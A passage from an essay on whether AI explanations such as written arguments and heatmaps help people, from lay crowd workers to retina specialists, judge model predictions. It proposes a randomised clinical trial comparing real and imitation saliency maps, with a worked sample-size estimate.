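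With language models, an explanation is more often a written argument than a highlighted passage. Fok and Weld list one experiment, on questions about long documents, in which written arguments didn't produce better joint results. They also list two in which written arguments did so when people could interact with the system, and another in which they did so when the answers came from Wikipedia. A written argument may give the user something to check, but it can also persuade her without being checked, as the arguments for wrong answers to the logic questions did. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which studies an assistant that explains a system's advice in conversation, still treats doing better together than either partner does alone as a goal for the age of large language models. It also cites evidence that a tutorial about a system's limitations, which doesn't need to explain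 individual predictions, can reduce overreliance.

### From lay people to specialists

Most participants in these experiments were internet users judging birds, dogs or reviews for a few dollars. A retina specialist knows more, and a mistake matters more to her. Both differences could make maps more useful. She can recognise a lesion when a map highlights it, and the maze experiment suggests that people check more carefully when more is at stake. But she may have to grade hundreds of photographs a day, and unlike the people judging reviews, she usually won't learn straight away whether she was right.

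Experience with machine learning doesn't seem to help people use attributions better. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 researchers who knew the methods well. The five who used GradCAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw similar training pictures were right 76.7% of the time. The groups were tiny, but the experts who used GradCAM did no better than lay people with the same maps, who averaged 72.6%.

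The experiments with clinicians are a better guide than those with lay people, but both show that a prediction can change a decision considerably, while adding a map changes it little on average. The evidence is less clear when the prediction is wrong, as the randomised study's results were consistent with anything from slight harm to a worthwhile benefit. The systematic review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, and one of the eight tested people who weren't medical experts. The most favourable evidence concerns retinal photographs, so heatmaps may still help the specialist.

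### A trial that would settle it

For the retina network, a hospital could randomly assign specialists to four groups, all of which would see the photograph and the network's grade. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see a calibrated confidence score, and the third would see the score and an integrated gradients map. The fourth would see the score and an imitation map from an edge detector, presented in the same way. If the real map helps no more than the imitation, its benefit doesn't come from information about the network and may come from prompting specialists to look at the photograph again.

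Each specialist would record their own grade, and an independent panel would determine the correct one. The hospital would report separately how often each group accepted the network's correct grades and corrected its wrong ones, for patients with and without the disease. The photographs should include both ordinary mistakes and mistakes caused by a shortcut the specialists haven't been told about, because a map might help with one kind but not the other.

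The trial would need many wrong grades. Suppose specialists normally correct 60% of them, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, the number of wrong grades that each group has to read is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{0.1^2} \approx 353$$

If one grade in ten is wrong, each group would have to read more than 3,500 photographs, and in practice even more, because readings by the same specialist tend to be similar. The hospital could reduce this to about 1,060 readings per group, or about 30 each for 35 specialists, by making a third of the grades wrong. But specialists who see a wrong grade on every third photograph will become more suspicious than they would be at work, so some of them should also grade photographs with the usual share of mistakes.

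The map would pass if specialists who saw it corrected more wrong grades than specialists who saw only the confidence score or the imitation map, without overruling more correct grades. The hospital should also record how long each reading takes, and compare the map with a second specialist's opinion, allowing the same amount of time for each.
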